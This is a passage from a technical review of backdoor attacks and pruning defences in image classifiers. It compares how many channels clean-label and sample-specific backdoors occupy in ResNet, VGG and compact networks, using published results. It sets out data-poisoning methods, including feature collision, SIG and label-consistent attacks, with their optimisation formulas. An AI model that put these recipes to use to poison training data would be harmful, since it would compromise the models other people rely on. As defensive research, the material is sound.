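The batch-normalisation score is higher for strong responses. Suppose 10% of the training images carry a trigger that shifts a channel's output without changing its spread. D is 0.28 if the shift is five standard deviations, but only 0.006, about 44 times smaller, if the shift is one standard deviation. The method would therefore have difficulty detecting a backdoor made up of weak responses spread over many channels.

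The results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet are below, with clean accuracy in brackets. The defender had 5,000 clean images.

| Defence | WaNet: attack success | Input-aware: attack success | SSBA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% (61.47%) | 98.28% (61.40%) | 99.78% (66.51%) |
| Fine-pruning | 100.00% (53.65%) | 98.47% (52.67%) | 31.96% (53.36%) |
| ANP | 86.98% (54.82%) | 4.67% (61.39%) | 1.01% (60.98%) |
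| Entropy | 0.02% (60.53%) | 0.60% (61.26%) | 0.11% (64.20%) |
| Batch-normalisation mismatch | 0.01% (61.58%) | 0.60% (61.30%) | 0.01% (64.64%) |

The WaNet column shows a backdoor whose channels were hard to find but separable from normal classification. The batch-normalisation method removed the backdoor without lowering accuracy, whereas fine-pruning and ANP both lowered clean accuracy by more than six points and left it largely intact. Those two results alone would suggest a large backdoor entangled with normal classification, so judging a backdoor by whether it survives a defence can be misleading.

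The paper reports attack success rates, not channel counts, but its pruning rule limits how many channels the defence could have removed. Zheng and colleagues used u = 4 on Tiny ImageNet, for which Cantelli's inequality allows at most one seventeenth of a layer's channels, or 30 in a 512-channel layer. Across all layers of ResNet-18, the limit is 275 of the 4,800 channels, or 5.7%. Removing that many or fewer stopped all three attacks, so stopping them did not require removing a large part of the network. The same limit applies to BadNets, so the result doesn't show that a sample-specific backdoor uses as few channels as a patch backdoor.

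On CIFAR-10, with u = 3, the two methods reduced attack success to 2.80% and 3.39% for WaNet, and to 0.94% and 0.64% for the input-aware attack. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. These results are consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding of prominent backdoor channels in their own networks.

The WaNet and input-aware results may not reflect the full attacks, because Zheng and colleagues say that they test only attacks that work by poisoning data. If they left out the noise mode or the penalty for reusable triggers, their networks may have learned the easy shared feature that those steps are meant to prevent. This concern doesn't apply to SSBA, where the attacker never controls training. Both methods almost eliminated the SSBA backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by about two points, so a few of the channels they removed probably also contributed to normal classification.

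## Clean-label attacks

A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, so a network that learns the trigger learns it alongside the ordinary features of the target class. The same channels might carry both, in which case a defender would have to remove more channels and lose more clean accuracy.

### Why correct labels hide the trigger

The usual training loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. Each training step pushes that label's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the network can already recognize birds. It might give p = 0.01 for a truck labelled "bird" and p = 0.99 for a real bird, so 1 − p is 0.99 for the truck and 0.01 for the bird. The push is therefore about a hundred times larger for the truck, and the trigger is the only useful clue to the truck's label.

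Turner and colleagues found that 75 CIFAR-10 images carrying the BadNets patch were enough for a very effective attack when they also changed the labels. When they put the patch only on target-class images, the attack failed with fewer than 300 poisoned images.

In the adversarial-noise version of their label-consistent attack, the attacker takes a separately trained network and finds

x_adv = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises loss(x′, y)

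where x is a target-class image and y its correct label. The attacker then adds the trigger to x_adv and keeps the label. With 75 such images, the attack passed 50% success on half of the classes.

The adversarial noise lowers p, which strengthens the push. It probably also helps by adding features of a wrong class, so the trigger has to outweigh evidence for another label, as it must when the attacker uses it on a real truck. Blurring an image makes it hard to classify without adding such evidence, and Turner and colleagues suggest that this is why their generative-model version, whose images looked blurry, worked less well. Similarly, a little random noise strengthened the attack, but a lot hid the image's content and made the attack ineffective.

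They also checked whether the network had learned the poisoned images' content by measuring its loss on 300 poisoned car images without the trigger. The loss stayed high throughout training, although the network classified ordinary images well, so it was relying heavily on the trigger to classify the poisoned ones.

SIG leaves the content alone and adds a signal that the network can easily detect. For traffic signs, Barni and colleagues added the same wave to every row:

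v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

Here i is the row, j the column, m the image width, f the number of cycles and Δ the height of the wave. They trained with f = 6 and Δ = 20 brightness levels out of 255.

In this kind of training, the signal appears only on images that already belong to the target class, so it may be too weak to make the network mislabel images from other classes. The attacker can compensate by making the signal stronger at test time. In one digit test, Barni and colleagues added a brightness ramp of strength 30 to 30% of the training 4s. The network then labelled 67% of other digits as 4 when they carried the same ramp, and 90% when the ramp had strength 80. On traffic signs, with a 50 km/h sign as the target, other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to make the network misclassify as the target. The network seems to add the evidence from the trigger to the evidence from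 the image.

### Feature collision

Feature collision began as an attack without a trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used it to make a network misclassify one chosen test image. The attacker starts from a base image b, such as a frog, and a chosen image t, such as an aeroplane, and finds the poison image

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

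where f(x) is the list of activations just before the final layer. The first term makes the poison resemble the aeroplane inside the network. The second keeps it looking like a frog to a person, who therefore labels it "frog". As the network learns to accept that label, it may start to call the nearby aeroplane a frog as well.

When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layer, a single poison image succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and the boundary between the classes rotated by an average of 23 degrees. When they retrained every layer, they needed about 50 poison images for success rates of up to 60%, and the boundary hardly moved. Retraining instead changed filters in the early layers, which moved the poison images back among the frog images. This is direct evidence that clean-label poison can alter the filters a network uses for ordinary images, although the attack targets a single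 image.

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* uses a quite different version, which poisons 8% of the data and aims to make the model classify a whole source class (cars, in CIFAR-10) as the target class (aeroplanes). The paper also groups this version with attacks that manipulate training. Because of these differences, its channel count, the highest of the twelve attacks, doesn't isolate the effect of correct labels.

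### The argument for shared channels

In a poisoned bird image, the bird and the trigger both support the label "bird". A channel that responds to either can help the network, so training does not particularly favor separate channels for the two. Barni and colleagues wanted their signal to be detectable in the "same (or similar) feature space" that the network uses for clean images. If a backdoor shares channels with clean features, removing those channels also removes evidence for the target class.

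Training doesn't particularly favor using the same channels for the trigger and the image content, since a separate trigger channel would lower the loss just as well. Turner and colleagues' loss test suggests that the label-consistent attack encourages a separate channel, because the network doesn't learn to classify the poisoned images by their content. If intact content leads to sharing, the trigger and the content should share more channels under SIG than under the label-consistent attack.

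The CIFAR-10 counts suggest the opposite, because RNP and ANP both removed many more channels for the label-consistent attack than for SIG. ANP also removed slightly fewer channels for SIG than for BadNets.

### Accuracy lost on CIFAR-10

Wu and Wang used the same ANP mask threshold for every attack, so the accuracy losses are easier to compare than those in the twelve-attack test. The table gives averages over five runs on ResNet-18, with 500 clean images for the defence.

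| Attack | Labels changed? | Attack success after ANP | Accuracy lost to ANP (points) | Attack success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Yes | 0.45% | 3.5 | 5.34% |
| Blended | Yes | 0.46% | 1.4 | 65.39% |
| Label-consistent | No | 3.98% | 1.1 | 3.40% |
| SIG | No | 0.28% | 0.2 | 0.32% |

Accuracy fell least for the two clean-label attacks, the opposite of what the shared-channel argument implies. The label-consistent attack did have a higher success rate after ANP than the others, but that rate varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.83 points.

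SIG also gave the network the kind of sensitivity that ANP relies on. When Wu and Wang perturbed the weights of a SIG network, it assigned most of the misclassified clean images to the target class, as their BadNets network did. Their clean network favoured a different class.

The fine-pruning results don't fit the argument well either. Channels that serve the target class should be active on clean images of that class, so fine-pruning would tend to keep them. Yet with only 50 clean images, fine-pruning reduced the label-consistent attack's success rate to 1.35%, whereas fine-tuning alone left it at 50.25% on average. Pruning the less active channels in the last layer seems to have helped, although the fine-tuning results varied enormously between runs.

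Zheng and colleagues, working in another laboratory, found the label-consistent attack much harder to remove and call it the most robust attack in their CIFAR-10 tests. Its success rate was still 99.36% after fine-pruning. ANP reduced the rate to 11.76% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.99% to 91.13%. Against BadNets, ANP left a success rate of 3.53% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Taken alone, these results seem to support the shared-channel argument.

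But their entropy method, which uses the poisoned training data to find backdoor channels, cut the success rate of the same label-consistent attack to 0.91% and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. Its pruning rule can't remove more than a tenth of any layer. So the backdoor could be removed without most of the accuracy loss that ANP caused.

On Tiny ImageNet, ANP reduced accuracy by 5.9 points for the label-consistent attack and 7.5 points for BadNets. The label-consistent attack was already weak on this dataset before ANP, at 56.58%.

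### ImageNet photographs and traffic signs

The RNP paper also tested clean-label attacks on a twelve-class subset of ImageNet, using ResNet-34, and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The researchers couldn't reproduce the label-consistent attack on the ImageNet subset. Each cell below gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Attack | Before pruning | After ANP | After RNP |
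|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 100% (88.53%) | 10.25% (85.21%) | 5.80% (85.83%) |
| ImageNet subset | Trojan | 100% (89.79%) | 7.48% (87.41%) | 0.59% (89.30%) |
| ImageNet subset | Blended | 99.90% (89.44%) | 6.21% (86.40%) | 5.54% (86.89%) |
| ImageNet subset | SIG | 73.78% (88.18%) | 25.53% (52.52%) | 15.20% (84.15%) |
| ImageNet subset | Feature collision | 95.77% (88.95%) | 42.69% (53.01%) | 17.23% (83.36%) |
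| GTSRB | BadNets | 100% (96.83%) | 3.59% (95.37%) | 0.16% (95.49%) |
| GTSRB | Blended | 100% (96.71%) | 2.59% (94.57%) | 1.64% (95.54%) |
| GTSRB | Label-consistent | 68.65% (95.53%) | 5.80% (91.32%) | 0% (94.24%) |
| GTSRB | SIG | 85.13% (96.33%) | 0% (22.89%) | 5.74% (94.91%) |

ANP's results for SIG seem to strongly support the idea of shared channels. ANP lowered accuracy by 36 points on the ImageNet subset and 73 on GTSRB, compared with about 3 points or less for the attacks with changed labels. The 0% attack success rate on GTSRB is weak evidence that ANP removed the backdoor, because a network that misclassifies three quarters of ordinary signs may simply have stopped giving the target label.

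RNP avoided most of this damage. On GTSRB, it reduced SIG's success rate to 5.74% while lowering clean accuracy by 1.4 points. On the ImageNet subset, it weakened the attack more than ANP did and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. The researchers tuned ANP's settings for each attack, so lighter pruning presumably left the backdoor working. If so, ANP's pruning order placed many useful channels ahead of the backdoor channels.

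A smaller effect remains on the ImageNet subset. RNP lost 4.0 points for SIG and 5.6 for feature collision, compared with 0.5 to 2.7 for the other three attacks, and it left more of these two backdoors in place. One would expect this if some channels were shared. The RNP paper instead suggests that both attacks become more effective on high-resolution images, but SIG's success rate before pruning was lower on the ImageNet subset than on CIFAR-10 (73.78% against 90.86%).

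### Labels, noise and the number of poisoned images

The label-consistent attack and BadNets differ in several ways, which confounds comparisons between them. In Wu and Wang's tests, BadNets used a 3×3 checkerboard in one corner, while the label-consistent attack used one in each corner. The extra copies keep the trigger visible when the image is cropped or flipped during training. The label-consistent attack also changed pixels by up to 16 brightness levels to make the images harder to classify.

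Trigger shape alone can't explain why ANP did worse on the label-consistent attack, because Zheng and colleagues used random 3×3 patterns for both attacks. Adversarial noise is a more likely cause, since SIG also leaves labels unchanged but doesn't use such noise. The noise adds features of other classes to images labelled as the target class, and the network may need extra channels to handle that conflict.

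Two variants of RNP give this explanation some support. One prunes straight after unlearning, without learning masks. The other replaces unlearning with training towards a wrong label.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, no mask learning | Clean accuracy, wrong-label training |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 40.50% | 80.58% |
| SIG | 29.49% | 93.78% |
| Label-consistent | 11.82% | 71.12% |

The label-consistent attack had the lowest accuracy in both columns, whereas SIG had the highest in the second. If correct labels were the main problem, the two attacks should have had more similar results. The label-consistent attack was also one of two attacks for which RNP's clean accuracy fell sharply as the defender used more clean data. The researchers suspect that the attack's image-wide pattern gets confused with clean features.

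The attacks also differ in how many images they poison. Wu and Wang poisoned 80% of the target class for both clean-label attacks, which is 8% of CIFAR-10. This matches the 8% in the RNP paper and suggests that the paper's figure refers to the whole training set. For BadNets, Wu and Wang relabelled 5% of the images from the other classes. They counted 7,250 images in the resulting target class, of which 2,250, or 31%, carried the trigger. When 80% of the target-class images carry the trigger, the network has more opportunity to associate it with that class, whatever the original labels were. The poisoning rate also affects the channel count directly, as ANP's count for SIG was higher at 10% poisoning than at 5%.

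A clean-label attacker can't poison more images than the target class contains. In practice the limit is lower, because the network still needs some target-class images without the trigger. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class, the network misclassified all of that class's ordinary images. The ImageNet subset has 12,406 training images, or about 1,034 per class, so poisoning 8% of it would use up 96% of an average class. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, points out that a whole class in CIFAR-100 is 1% of the data. A comparison at equal poisoning rates is therefore impossible on many datasets.

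No published study appears to have counted channels for the same trigger with and without changed labels. Turner and colleagues' BadNets comparison comes closest, but it measured only attack success. SIG's wave would suit such a test because it works without adversarial noise. A researcher could train one network with the wave added to 4,000 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images and a second with it added to 4,000 images from other classes, relabelled as aeroplanes, then compare how many channels must be pruned from each to reach the same attack success rate. Training a third network with adversarial noise also added to the aeroplane images would show how many channels the noise accounts for.

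Without such a control, even a large difference in pruning resistance wouldn't be evidence that the labels caused it. Xu and colleagues built an attack called Grond that repeatedly prunes suspicious channels while it trains the backdoor, which spreads the backdoor through the network. Adding the same step to other common attacks made most of them harder to remove by methods that inspect the weights.

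### Newer clean-label attacks

*Narcissus* (2022) introduced a clean-label attack that needs far fewer poisoned images. The attacker needs only examples of the target class and alters at most 0.05% of the training data, or 25 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. None of the defences tested there fully removed the trigger. Because the trigger is built from knowledge of the target class alone, it may plausibly share that class's channels, but the paper's success rates don't measure channel use.

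Later tests haven't provided channel counts for clean-label attacks. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that few considered these attacks. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the defences that suppressed Narcissus most strongly reduced clean accuracy below 10%. The best compromise, a training-time defence called Trap and Replace, left about 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues didn't run fine-pruning, ANP or RNP, so their results don't include channel counts.

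In their detection tests, BAN, which detects backdoors by perturbing a network's weights much as ANP does, missed the Narcissus backdoors that worked. Narcissus may therefore lack the unusually sensitive channels that BadNets creates, though this evidence is indirect. RNP and ANP also performed poorly against BadNets when the attacker poisoned very few images, so the low poisoning rate, rather than the correct labels, could explain BAN's failure.

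## VGG and ResNet compared

Most of the channel counts so far come from ResNet-18. VGG has no skip connections, so the same trigger might occupy a different number of channels in VGG than in ResNet-18, or it might occupy the same number but the channels might be easier to find.

### How a skip connection could change the count

In VGG-16, the trigger's signal must pass through all 13 convolutional layers, so a backdoor needs at least 13 channels, one per layer. A defender can stop the backdoor by removing its channels from any one layer. *Progressive Skeletonization* (2020), a paper on pruning networks before training, points out that a ResNet can lose an entire convolutional layer and still pass signals through the skip connection, whereas VGG needs every layer to keep some weights.

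In principle, ResNet-18 could carry a signal with only four channels, one in its first layer and one in each of the three 1×1 convolutions on its shortcuts. A real backdoor would probably need more, because each of those convolutions uses only one in four positions of its input. Still, a ResNet backdoor could use fewer channels than a VGG backdoor but require a defender to remove more channels.

The extra removals come from the addition at the end of each block. In each of ResNet-18's four groups of layers, three convolutions add their outputs into the same channel positions. If all three contribute to the trigger's signal in position 17, the defender may have to remove channel 17 from each of them. A backdoor in ten positions would then count as 30 channels, while removing ten channels could stop a backdoor that passes through ten channels of a VGG layer.

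The pruning method also affects the count of backdoor channels. According to *OrthoReg* (2020), a paper on shrinking networks, earlier methods generally removed a channel from a block's input together with the matching channel from its output. *OrthoReg* prunes the two independently and fills the gaps with zeros. ANP and RNP also give every channel its own mask, so they can remove one channel that contributes to a position and leave the others.

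Skip connections can raise the count even if they have no effect on the backdoor. *Efficient Inference of CNNs via Channel Pruning* (2019) found that ResNet-50 generally tolerated the loss of channels better than VGG-16. It attributes this to skip connections, which let a signal go through or around each residual block, so i blocks provide 2ⁱ routes from input to output. ResNet-18 has eight blocks and therefore 256 routes, while VGG has one. A defender who prunes until clean accuracy has dropped by two points may remove more channels from a ResNet simply because its accuracy falls more slowly.

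### Do backdoors use the skip connections?

In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) weakened the skip connections in backdoored ResNet-18 networks. They multiplied a connection's signal by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the block produced F(x) + γx instead of F(x) + x. For both BadNets and WaNet, lowering γ in certain layers reduced attack success faster than clean accuracy. The most sensitive layers were similar for the two attacks and were not necessarily the first or last.

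The clearest result came from a BadNets network trained on German traffic signs. Removing the skip connection in the critical layer cut attack success from 95.38% to 0.65%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.25% to 97.61%. The backdoor evidently depended on the skip connection much more than normal classification did. On CIFAR-10, the same removal cut BadNets attack success to 0%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 14.30%. With accuracy that low, the network may have stopped giving the target label for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

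When Yang and colleagues instead weakened the gradients through all the skip connections during training, attack success hardly changed. Backdoors can therefore use skip connections but don't need them. This is consistent with attacks also working on VGG, which has no skip connections.

The shared channel positions in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* are further evidence that the trigger's signal travels along the skip connections, although the published plot covers only 144 selected channels. The paper also reports that backdoor channels tend to have strong connections to backdoor channels in the previous layer, so the signal could also pass from layer to layer.

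A defender can block both routes by pruning the same channel position in every layer of a group. By pruning only the last three convolutional layers or blocks, the defence in that paper cut the success rate of BadNets to 0.29% on VGG-16, 0.44% on ResNet-34 and 0.36% on a 101-layer ResNet. Skip connections therefore don't always protect a backdoor from pruning in late layers. The results can't show which network needed more channels removed, because each used a different dataset.

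### BackdoorBench's activation ratio

Wu and colleagues compared three networks in BackdoorBench: PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network that, like ResNet, has skip connections. They poisoned 1% of the training images with BadNets, Blended, SSBA, WaNet or BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image.

Blended worked about equally well on all three networks, and BadNets was especially effective on VGG. SSBA, WaNet and BPP generally had lower success rates on VGG than on the other two.

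To look for the cause, Wu and colleagues defined a backdoor activation ratio. They run a set of images through the network, half of them clean and half triggered. For each channel, they pick the k images that activate it most strongly and work out what share of them carry the trigger. The layer's ratio is the highest share that any of its channels reaches:

ratio = max over channels of (triggered images among the top k) / k

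A ratio of 1 means that at least one channel responds most strongly to triggered images. A layer with one such channel gets the same score as a layer with 500, so the ratio does not measure how many there are.

Taking the maximum also makes the ratio depend on k. A channel unaffected by the trigger should score about 0.5, but the highest score among many such channels will be higher by chance. With 512 such channels and k = 10, at least one would almost certainly score 0.9 or more. With k = 100, the highest score would typically be about 0.65.

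VGG had a higher ratio than the other networks for BadNets and a lower one for SSBA, WaNet and BPP, particularly on CIFAR-100. In the January 2024 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues suggested that VGG's lack of residual connections scatters the activation of these three backdoors. They thought its plain convolutional design might be good at detecting simple features such as the white blocks in BadNets.

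The low ratios could come from scattering, where each backdoor is spread thinly over many channels and none responds mainly to triggered images. They could also occur if VGG barely learned the backdoors, since these attacks worked less well on it. VGG also classified CIFAR-100 images less accurately after clean training, reaching 66.48%, compared with 70.97% for PreAct-ResNet18 and 73.46% for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

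The July 2024 version supports the simpler reading. In it, Wu and colleagues report that the three networks' ratios closely follow their attack success rates. They no longer mention scattering and instead suggest that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's activation. They published the paper in a journal in August 2025.

The backdoor could still be scattered across VGG's channels. One could test for this by poisoning more of VGG's training images until WaNet succeeds as often as it does on ResNet, and then comparing the ratios. A lower ratio in VGG would then be evidence that the backdoor has no dedicated channel. At least one of the three attacks can succeed often on VGG, since SSBA worked well on VGG-16 in Li and colleagues' ImageNet test.

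### Backdoors planted in known channels

In BDefects4NN, Xiao and colleagues chose the channels in advance and trained the backdoor into them, so they did not have to guess which channels carried it. They did this in VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

The researchers started with a clean network and ranked each layer's channels by how much they contributed to its output on clean images of the target class. They then selected channel sets in four sizes: one or two channels per layer, or 5%, 10% or 20% of the channels. For BadNets, Blended and Trojan, they fine-tuned only the selected channels and the final classifier on poisoned data. For a fourth attack, SRA, they trained a small separate network to recognise the trigger and put it in place of the selected channels, with no connections to the rest of the network.

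Xiao and colleagues kept a network only if switching off the planted channels reduced attack success by more than 50 percentage points. This left 1,654 networks across three datasets.

They next asked six methods to find the planted channels. Their overlap score, a weighted Jaccard index, is

score = (W × P) / U

where P is the number of planted channels, U is the number of channels that are planted, reported by the method, or both, and W is the share of the planted channels' total contribution that the method found. The contributions are measured on triggered images. If all channels contribute equally, the score is the number of correctly reported channels divided by U.

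Suppose there are 100 planted channels and a method reports 100, of which 50 are correct. U is then 150. If the channels contribute equally, W is 0.5 and the score is 33%. If the 50 correct channels account for 80% of the total contribution, the score rises to 53%.

Xiao and colleagues specified how many channels each method should report in each layer, except for fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, which examined only the layer before the classifier. The methods therefore didn't have to estimate how many channels carried the backdoor. Choosing channels at random would score roughly q/(2 − q) when a share q of each layer's channels is planted, or 11% for the largest sets.

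### Where the factor of 2.21 comes from

Xiao and colleagues found that the methods were about 2.21 times as effective on VGG as on ResNet, and suggested that ResNet's skip connections may make the backdoor channels harder to find. The table gives the average CIFAR-10 scores over all four set sizes. SLICER looks for channels that contribute little on clean images, and deepmufl makes small changes to the network and tests their effects.

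| Method | VGG-13 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10.1% | 1.9% | 5.4 |
| SLICER | 16.9% | 8.1% | 2.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| deepmufl | 8.9% | 5.5% | 1.6 |
| ANP | 41.0% | 31.1% | 1.3 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 43.5% | 40.1% | 1.1 |

The 2.21 figure is the average of the six ratios, and Neural Cleanse strongly affects this average even though it finds few channels in either kind of network. Averaging the scores before dividing gives a ratio of only 1.4. For the two methods that worked best, the gap between VGG and ResNet was small.

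Depth may account for part of ANP's gap between VGG and ResNet. Its average was 36.2% on ResNet-18, not far below VGG's 41.0%, but only 26.1% on ResNet-34. The planted ResNets were also worse classifiers, averaging about 81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 87% for the VGG networks. The lower accuracy could affect ANP, which relies on errors on clean images.

Skip connections do offer a possible explanation for the low Neural Cleanse score. The method examines a single layer, so its score depends on how much of the backdoor's contribution lies in that layer. A VGG backdoor must pass through that layer, whereas part of a ResNet backdoor can bypass it through a skip connection.

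The pruning results fit this explanation. In networks with one or two planted channels per layer, removing the channels that Neural Cleanse identified reduced attack success by 85 points on VGG-13 and 78 on VGG-16, but by only 33 on ResNet-18 and 22 on ResNet-34. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point in every case. But Neural Cleanse may also have picked the wrong channels more often in the ResNets. Removing only the known planted channels in that layer would show whether the signal can bypass it.

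Xiao and colleagues tried removing all the planted channels at once. Averaged over the four set sizes, this cut attack success by about 93 points in VGG and 90 in ResNet. Skip connections gave the backdoor little protection once the defender knew every channel to remove. The large drops are less surprising because Xiao and colleagues had already discarded networks whose backdoors largely survived this removal.

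### Larger planted sets and WideResNet

Xiao and colleagues also planted BadNets in WideResNet-16-4, a 16-layer residual network with four times the usual width for its design. It has only about 2,250 channels at its standard layer widths, less than half as many as ResNet-18. The table compares the scores of the two best methods. The VGG and ResNet scores are averages over two networks and four attacks.

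| Method and network | 1–2 per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | under 2% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| Channel Lipschitz, VGG | 89.5% | 38.4% | 28.2% | 18.0% |
| Channel Lipschitz, ResNet | 74.2% | 39.7% | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Channel Lipschitz, WideResNet | 45.6% | 36.3% | 24.9% | 19.1% |
| ANP, VGG | 41.6% | 46.2% | 39.7% | 36.4% |
| ANP, ResNet | 26.9% | 32.0% | 33.7% | 31.9% |
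| ANP, WideResNet | 7.5% | 12.3% | 14.6% | 15.9% |

Across the four VGG and ResNet networks, the channel Lipschitz method's average score fell from 81.83% for the smallest sets to 18.80% for the largest. If all planted channels contributed equally, the method would have found about 90% of them in the smallest sets and 32% in the largest, where guessing would find 20%.

This is probably because the method looks for channels with unusually large weights. Training may produce such weights when only one or two channels per layer carry the whole backdoor, but each channel can contribute less when a fifth of the layer is available. A defender who finds only a few channels with this method therefore can't assume that the backdoor uses only a few, because the method may have missed those with smaller weights.

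The method scored higher on VGG than on ResNet only for the smallest sets, and it scored slightly higher on ResNet for the 5% and 20% sets. If skip connections hid backdoor channels in general, it should have scored lower on ResNet at every size. ANP did score lower on ResNet at every size, so its results fit that explanation better.

WideResNet also gives mixed support to the idea that skip connections hide backdoor channels. ANP did far worse on it than on the ordinary ResNets, and for the largest sets it was only a little better than guessing. The choice of attack doesn't explain this, because ANP did better against BadNets than against SRA on ResNet-18. But for the largest sets, the channel Lipschitz method scored nearly the same on WideResNet as on VGG. The skip connections therefore can't be hiding WideResNet's channels from every method, and ANP's poor results may have more to do with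 how it ranks channels in that network.

### Comparing the two explanations

Scattering would make some backdoors harder to locate in VGG, while Xiao and colleagues think backdoors are harder to locate in ResNet. These explanations come from very different experiments, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | BackdoorBench | BDefects4NN |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks behind the explanation | SSBA, WaNet and BPP | BadNets, Blended, Trojan and SRA |
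| How the backdoor got in | Training with 1% of images poisoned | Planted in chosen channels |
| Measurement | Highest share of triggered images among a channel's top k | Overlap between planted and reported channels |
| Result | Lower in VGG | Higher in VGG |
| Explanation offered | Scattered activation, later replaced by amplification in residual networks | Skip connections hide the channels |

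Both experiments included BadNets and Blended, but of these two only BadNets differed clearly between architectures in BackdoorBench. The BadNets results from the two experiments are compatible. VGG had a higher activation ratio, so at least one of its channels responded more selectively to the trigger, which should make that channel easier to find. Neither experiment measured how many channels the backdoor used.

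BDefects4NN didn't include WaNet or BPP, so it can't settle the question for them. Xiao and colleagues did plant three further attacks in VGG-13, including one with a less visible trigger. ANP scored 44% to 55% on that attack. With the smallest sets, this was about 1 point above its VGG-13 average for the original four attacks, and with the other sets it was 9 to 12 points above. The channel Lipschitz method, however, scored 11 to 18 points below its average. Whether a subtle trigger makes planted channels harder to find in VGG therefore depends on the method. Xiao and colleagues didn't repeat this test on ResNet.

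### The limits of planted backdoors

The smallest planted sets used one or two channels per layer, which amounts to between 13 and 26 channels in VGG-16 and at most 40 in ResNet-18. Average attack success on CIFAR-10 was still 99.56% for VGG-16 and 98.88% for ResNet-18, so neither architecture needs to devote hundreds of channels to these attacks. Except in SRA, the planted channels could still use signals from the rest of the network, so these are not complete counts of the channels involved.

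Ordinary training might spread the backdoor across many more channels. It updates every channel, so several can learn to detect the trigger even if one would be enough. Xiao and colleagues chose to plant backdoors partly because poisoning a whole network could spread the backdoor to all its neurons.

In VGG-13, planted backdoors and an ordinary BadNets backdoor produced similar relative changes in the channels' weights and responses to the trigger. This suggests that planted channels are reasonable test cases for methods that look for such changes. But similar changes per channel don't imply that the backdoors use a similar number of channels, and the comparison didn't include a ResNet.

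Xiao and colleagues fixed the number of channels in each planted set before training, so their experiment can't show whether VGG or ResNet would have used more channels without that constraint. Attack success averaged above 98% at every set size in all four CIFAR-10 networks, whether the set held a few channels per layer or a fifth of them.

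## Compact networks

A channel in ResNet-18 or VGG-19 has thousands of weights, while the average in networks designed for phones is under two hundred. Researchers have found it harder to prune backdoors from these compact networks without losing clean accuracy. This may be because the backdoors take up more of the channels, but the networks' structure suggests other explanations too.

### How compact networks save weights

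An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 192 input maps and 192 output maps has 9 × 192 × 192 = 331,776 weights, because each filter covers every input map. Compact networks can replace it with a depthwise convolution, which has one 3×3 filter per map, followed by a 1×1 convolution. Together these have 9 × 192 + 192 × 192 = 38,592 weights, about a ninth as many.

MobileNetV2 consists mainly of inverted bottlenecks. A typical block receives 32 channels. A 1×1 convolution expands them to 192, a depthwise convolution filters each of the 192 separately, and another 1×1 convolution projects the result back to 32. The blocks are called inverted because those in ResNet-50 are wide at the ends and narrow in the middle. A skip connection joins the input and output in the 10 of MobileNetV2's 17 blocks where the two have the same shape.

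EfficientNet-B0 uses similar blocks and adds a squeeze-and-excitation step after each depthwise convolution. This step turns every wide channel up or down according to what is in the whole image:

zₖ = average of hₖ over all positions

s = sigmoid(W₂ · a(W₁ · z))

new hₖ = sₖ × hₖ

W₁ and W₂ are small weight matrices. W₁ reduces the averages to a list of 4 to 48 numbers, and W₂ expands that list into one factor per channel. The function a is a simple nonlinearity, and the sigmoid keeps each factor sₖ between 0 and 1.

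### What removing one channel does

If a defender removes a channel from a ResNet layer, each filter in the next layer loses only one of its inputs. In an inverted bottleneck, removing an expansion channel also disables the depthwise filter it feeds.

Removing a channel affects a narrow layer more than a wide one. Some of MobileNetV2's blocks output only 24 channels, so removing one takes away about 4% of the block's output. In ResNet-18, the narrowest layers have 64 channels, so removing one takes away 1.6%. Seven of MobileNetV2's blocks also lack a skip connection that could carry information past the removed channel.

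With squeeze-and-excitation, removing channel k changes its average zₖ, which can alter the factor applied to every other channel in the layer. Changing one average among 1,152 probably has little effect, but if a defender removes hundreds of channels, the squeeze-and-excitation step receives inputs unlike any it received in training.

Even a compact network may work well without a few of the channels in its wide layers. A wide layer in MobileNetV2, for example, can have 960 channels.

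### Few weights, many channels

Adding up the standard layer widths gives these totals:

| Channels | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| First and last convolutions | 1,312 | 1,312 |
| Expansion | 7,104 | 8,928 |
| Depthwise | 7,136 | 8,960 |
| Projection | 1,504 | 1,808 |
| **Total** | **17,056** | **21,008** |

MobileNetV2 has about a fifth as many weights as ResNet-18 but more than three times as many channels. The next table gives the figures for ten-class versions of the networks in this section.

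| Network | Weights | Channels | Weights per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 20.0 million | 5,504 | 3,600 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 4,800 | 2,300 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 26,560 | 890 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 million | 21,008 | 190 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 million | 17,056 | 130 |

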